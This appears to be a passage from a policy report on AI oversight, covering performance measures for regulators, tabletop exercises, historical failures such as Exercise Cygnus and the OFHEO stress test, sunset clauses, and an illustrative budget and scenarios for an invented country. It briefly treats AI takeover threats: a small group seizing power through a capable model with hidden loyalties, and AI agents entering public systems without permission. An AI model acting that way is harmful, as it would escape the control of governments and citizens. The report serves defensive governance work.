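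Elections work faster but depend on what voters can find out, and much of the campaign money in 2026 paid for advertisements that did not mention AI. Slow adoption is probably the most reliable of the three brakes for public services, but it offers much less protection inside the AI companies or in agencies under pressure to cut costs.

These checks have limited some of the processes already under way. They are less certain to limit the two predicted processes, because judges need officials to carry out their rulings and protesters need a government that depends on them. The table lists signs that a legislature could watch for while officials still carry out court rulings and the government still depends on voters.

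| Mechanism | Early sign | Institutional remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers cannot judge what they see | Staff stop finding problems that companies have not pointed out, and miss errors planted as a test | Permanent technical posts; a second opinion from experts whom the company does not pay |
| People approve machine output unchecked | Reviewers overturn far fewer decisions than audits find to be wrong | Proof that human review works before an agency adopts a system; a limit on cases per reviewer |
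| Companies shape the rules | Drafts repeatedly change in the industry's favour without a published reason; donors hide behind new corporations | Disclosure of original donors and of meetings held between drafts; independent advice for legislators |
| The state needs citizens less | Wages supply a falling share of tax revenue; machines replace police and soldiers | A yearly vote in the legislature on the use of AI revenue; a minimum number of people, with a right to refuse unlawful orders, in the police and armed forces |
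| A small group seizes power with AI | A few people control a highly capable model, and nobody else can read its records | A statutory list of orders that public AI systems must refuse; approval by two institutions for changes to their instructions; audits for hidden loyalties |

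## Testing the arrangements and revising them on a schedule

Australia learned how slowly news of an AI incident could reach its government only when one happened. A government can discover such delays sooner by measuring how its oversight performs in ordinary months and by rehearsing emergencies. Its legal powers may not work in practice. Engin and colleagues warn that a state's authority over digital systems can be "formally asserted and practically unverifiable", because a regulator can order a company to be transparent without being able to tell whether it has complied.

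### Five measures of performance

| Measure | How to calculate it | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Days from incident to official knowledge | From the first unauthorised action in the logs to the first notice that reaches a named official | Company logs and the official's record of receipt |
| Days from knowledge to a lawful order | From that notice to an order that independent lawyers think a court would uphold | Case files, or exercises if there are no real cases |
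| Share of technical evidence from regulated companies | Findings based on a company's own tests, divided by all technical findings behind a decision | The regulator's written reasons |
| Vacancies in expert posts | Days that posts stood empty, divided by all the post-days in the budget | Payroll records |
| Share of decisions reversed after review | Decisions that officials change, divided by decisions they review | Appeals, plus a random sample that other officials decide again |

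The first figure was 84 days in the Medicare breach. This figure can rise when oversight improves, because a regulator that makes companies search old logs will learn about old break-ins. Auditors should therefore group incidents by the year they happened.

The figure also depends on a duty to report, which Britain does not yet have for AI incidents. In October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a major attack like Australia's "likely, if not inevitable". According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the government was still considering how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the duty might apply only to operators of essential services, not AI companies.

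An official can improve the second figure by issuing hasty orders, so the count should stop only at an order that is likely to survive in court. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 came quickly, but lawyers doubted its legal basis.

For the third, suppose a regulator relies on 40 technical findings and the company ran the tests behind 30 of them. The company's share is 75%, even if the regulator's staff wrote up all 40. A target of zero would be unwise because companies hold the logs, but someone outside the company should have repeated the tests that decided the case.

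The audit should list senior posts separately, because an overall vacancy rate can hide the most important gap. If one post in fifty is empty, the rate is only 2%, even if that post is the head of testing.

A low reversal rate is as ambiguous here as in human review of AI decisions, and small samples make it harder to interpret. If reviewers reverse 3 of 50 decisions, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. A small regulator may need several years of data to detect a change in the rate.

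The national audit office should collect all five figures and send them to the legislature's AI committee, because a regulator has an incentive to rate its own work favorably.

### What exercises have found

Most governments have dealt with few serious AI incidents, so they must get some of this information from exercises. In a table-top exercise, officials receive news of an invented crisis and decide what they would do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

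In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model that the government had publicly backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with published weights and few safeguards. Ministers could still pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that no longer solved the problem.

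The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a crisis. They had no reliable way to test the model and depended on the developer's account of its risks. They also did not know how exposed essential services were, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it was paying.

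Only about fifty people took part, and the designers chose a scenario that would strain any government. The exercises are therefore good evidence of what officials would lack in such a crisis, though not of how likely one is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in an American series asked for similar things, including rapid technical analysis and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis. RAND also ran that series, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the organisers were unrelated.

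An exercise can also improve a plan before anyone needs it. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two exercises on AI incidents and used the second to test a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The playbook dealt mainly with sharing information. Two years later, the wider federal response was still at an early stage. Raunak and Cihon (2026) described their task as "sketching the problem space" in *AI Incident Management*, a set of Commerce Department slides.

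Exercises can prepare people for the wrong danger. In late 2026, about 1,800 people from 34 countries spent a week defending digital versions of their own power grids and satellite links in NATO's main cyberdefence exercise. One of Ireland's two teams lost control of its grid for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering it. That was useful practice, but The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) found AI, the day's great danger, "oddly peripheral" to the event.

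Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also planning for the political revolt that might follow a catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), an Axios report carried by Ya Libnan. They hope to shape the laws Washington would then consider. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. A legislature that has not done its own planning could rely on the companies' proposals right after a catastrophe, when it has the least time to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants governments at every level, including city councils, to hold exercises on how they would govern if advanced AI were everywhere.

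### Findings that nobody acted on

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The final report concluded that the country's plans were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Peters reports in *Lloyd* that the government kept the lessons secret from local councils, which were responsible for much of social care.

UK exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly exposed the same weaknesses in testing, isolation, border controls and hospital capacity. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that 14 of the 22 lessons officials had identified were still incomplete in June 2020, months into the pandemic. Scotland's preparedness board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, and Wales delayed its own work until the UK government had updated a strategy from 2011.

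Many witnesses said the Cygnus work missed its deadline because the government had left it short of staff by moving people to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. One minister answered that these preparations had made the country "match fit", since some 15,000 extra staff could later help with the pandemic. The Inquiry accepted that the no-deal planning had some benefits, but found that the Cygnus work would have missed its deadline anyway. It also blamed high staff turnover, and officials who wrote plans instead of building the capacity to carry them out.

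The UK Covid Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* says ministers accepted the three-month aim in general but said reports on the largest exercises might take up to 12 months. The three main days of Exercise Pegasus, the next national pandemic rehearsal, took place in September and October 2025. In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which already draws on early findings from the exercise, the UK government promises to publish the full report in winter 2026.

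Thousands of people took part in Pegasus, so a careful report takes time, but a year is too long to wait when AI models improve this quickly. Organisers could send the committee a two-page list of failures within two weeks and finish the full report later. Each failure needs a named official, a deadline and some money, and the next exercise should begin by testing whether that official has fixed it.

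### A stress test that the companies kept passing

Bank regulators use stress tests to calculate whether a bank would survive a hypothetical recession. An early American version was falsely reassuring for years. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee home loans. OFHEO took almost a decade to write its test. Both companies passed the first time, and OFHEO's director then called the test "a success".

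Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held more capital than their regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters in which it applied. The government took them over in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed part of the test to see why it had failed to detect the danger.

OFHEO had estimated its forecasting model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lenders had since changed how they chose borrowers. Defaults in the crisis were four to five times higher than the model forecast. The hypothetical recession was also too mild. In it, house prices rose for ten quarters before falling 11%, whereas actual prices fell 18%. Frame and colleagues calculate that regular updates and better data on borrowers would have revealed the shortage of capital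 a year earlier, and that also using the actual fall in prices would have revealed it by the end of 2006.

The test covered only loans that the companies already held, but loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it tested only released models and ignored those still in training.

Openness may have contributed to the failure, because the law required OFHEO to publish the whole model, which made any change slow and cumbersome. Business groups later sued over the secrecy of the models that the Federal Reserve uses in today's bank tests. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve voted six to one to propose publishing its models too, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve left the capital requirements linked to the tests unchanged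 until it could consider public feedback, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

A company that knows a test in advance can prepare for it without addressing the danger it is meant to measure, though banks can reasonably object to a secret stress test calculation that costs them billions. Publishing the test also brings less scrutiny than supporters hope, since the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* lists only five responses. An AI regulator could publish its methods, old questions and results, keep the current questions secret, and have the authority to replace them whenever developers release stronger models.

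### How revision fails and what has helped

Officials postpone reviews because they nearly always have a more urgent task, as the British pandemic boards found. Other reviews happen on time but examine misleading figures. English ambulance services once had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 2006, researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported that some services had altered the recorded times to meet the target. An AI company facing a 72-hour reporting deadline could likewise delay when it officially "becomes aware" of an incident.

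Companies can also use a review to weaken the rules that bind them, because they attend every meeting and the public rarely does. The Federal Reserve's case shows how hard this is to judge, since the groups that sued had a financial interest but also a fair complaint.

Texas has one of the longest records of dealing with these problems. Since 1977 it has set most state agencies to expire, usually after 12 years, unless the legislature votes to keep them. Before each vote, a sunset commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own staff, studies the agency. Texas has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies this way, though the changes it has made to surviving agencies probably matter more. About 35 states adopted similar laws in the 1970s and early 1980s. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, mostly because the reviews took a lot of legislators' time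 and closed few agencies.

Expiry dates also let politicians use a needed renewal as leverage for unrelated demands. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor used a bill that would keep the state's medical board from expiring to press for a special session on other subjects. The governor called the session, and the board stayed in operation.

Canada's banking law has a safer design. Banks lose their authority to do business unless Parliament renews the Bank Act, now normally every five years, so both the government and the industry want the review to happen. If Parliament dissolves for an election shortly before the deadline, banks can keep operating until 180 days after the new Parliament first meets. Parliament can still postpone the review, as it did when it moved a 2017 deadline to 2019.

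An expiry date achieves little if legislators don't know what they are renewing. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government a temporary power to obtain business records, then renewed it several times with only smaller changes. The public and many members did not know that officials were using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed this in 2013. The next expiry date, in 2015, forced another vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

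### A worked example, 2027 to 2046

The Centre for Future Generations recommends pairing scenarios with specific, quantified projections. To illustrate how that might work, this report uses an invented country of 20 million people with a parliamentary government and no frontier developer. It holds elections every four years in October, starting in 2028. All numbers, dates and events given for this country are illustrative.

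| First yearly budget, 2027 (all figures illustrative) | Posts | US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's technical analysts | 8 | 1.6 |
| Regulator's frontier AI unit | 40 | 10.0 |
| Incident investigators | 10 | 2.5 |
| Computing and access to models | – | 5.0 |
| Exercises and the audit of the five measures | – | 1.5 |
| Citizens' panel | – | 0.9 |
| Reserve for early reviews | – | 2.5 |
| Total | 58 | 24.0 |

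The total is $1.20 per person, close to what Britain spends per head on its AI Security Institute. The regulator pays an illustrative average of $250,000 per post, including overheads, because its other work depends on good engineers. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* gives the same reason for hiring AI experts into European governments at close to industry pay. The unit tests how models behave in the country's own language, hospitals and power grid, and obtains general results from larger countries instead of trying to test every model itself.

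The regulator reviews incidents, near misses, model updates and its dependence on suppliers every six months, which is within the range Xavier suggests. Parliament reviews the whole law by 31 March of every odd year from 2029. The duty to report incidents never expires, but the powers to suspend AI services and search company logs expire on 30 September 2029 and every four years after that. Each expiry date falls eleven months after an election, so each new parliament votes once on the powers without a campaign in progress. A rule like Canada's covers early elections.

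Three signposts start a review at once, with a report due in 90 days (illustrative thresholds):

- For 60 days, no trusted foreign institute can test a leading developer's new models before release. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American testing was complete, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Britain later regained access, but a smaller country would have less influence.
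- AI agents enter two essential public systems without permission within twelve months.
- Independent testers confirm that AI does more than half of the research at a leading developer without human supervision.

The table shows how the country's arrangements might change. "Delay" is the median number of days between an incident and officials learning of it, which is 45 in the country's first audit.

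| All entries illustrative | Slow progress | Steady progress | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | No signpost reached; 58 posts; $24 million; delay 20 days | Break-in signpost reached in October 2030; 80 posts; $36 million; delay 9 days | Research signpost reached in March 2028; 130 posts; $70 million; delay 2 days |
| 2036 | 45 posts; $18 million; suspension power has lapsed; delay 15 days | 110 posts; $55 million; research signpost reached in 2034; delay 4 days | 150 posts; $120 million, mostly for computing and backup systems; delay under a day |
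| 2046 | 30 posts; $12 million; sector regulators do most of the work | 140 posts; $80 million; the ninth review is complete | No useful budget estimate; at least 60 posts for people who can work without AI |

If progress is slow, the 2031 review finds that the frontier unit has too little to do. Parliament lets the suspension power lapse in 2033, and some engineers move to the health and finance regulators. By 2046 the country has saved money but has few people left who could examine a dangerous new model. It keeps the reporting duty and a yearly exercise so that it will notice if progress resumes.

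If AI progresses steadily, agents get into a water company and the tax office in 2030. The early review reports in January 2031, only two months before the regular one, so the signpost saves little time. Most of the changes come from the regular reviews, which update definitions and add staff as models improve. By 2046 the larger danger is that bored officials will copy the last report and change the dates. To guard against this, parliament gives every second review to experts from another country, starting with the fifth in 2037.

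In the accelerating case, the early review reports in June 2028, nine months before the first scheduled review. This is four months before an election, because signposts trigger reviews regardless of the electoral calendar. Parliament prepared for this in 2027 by voting on temporary powers that such a review could activate. These powers expire with the others in September 2029, so the new parliament decides whether to keep them.

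More money doesn't give the country control over a model in a foreign laboratory. The country can suspend a service at home, but by 2031 doing so might disable its hospitals. So by 2036 it spends more on backup systems and on testing shared with other small countries than on its own frontier unit. A detailed plan for 2046 would be guesswork, but parliament can still hold an exercise every year in which it orders a public AI system switched off and officials try to keep essential services running without it for a week. If they fail, ministers have 30 days to bring parliament a plan and a request to fund it.
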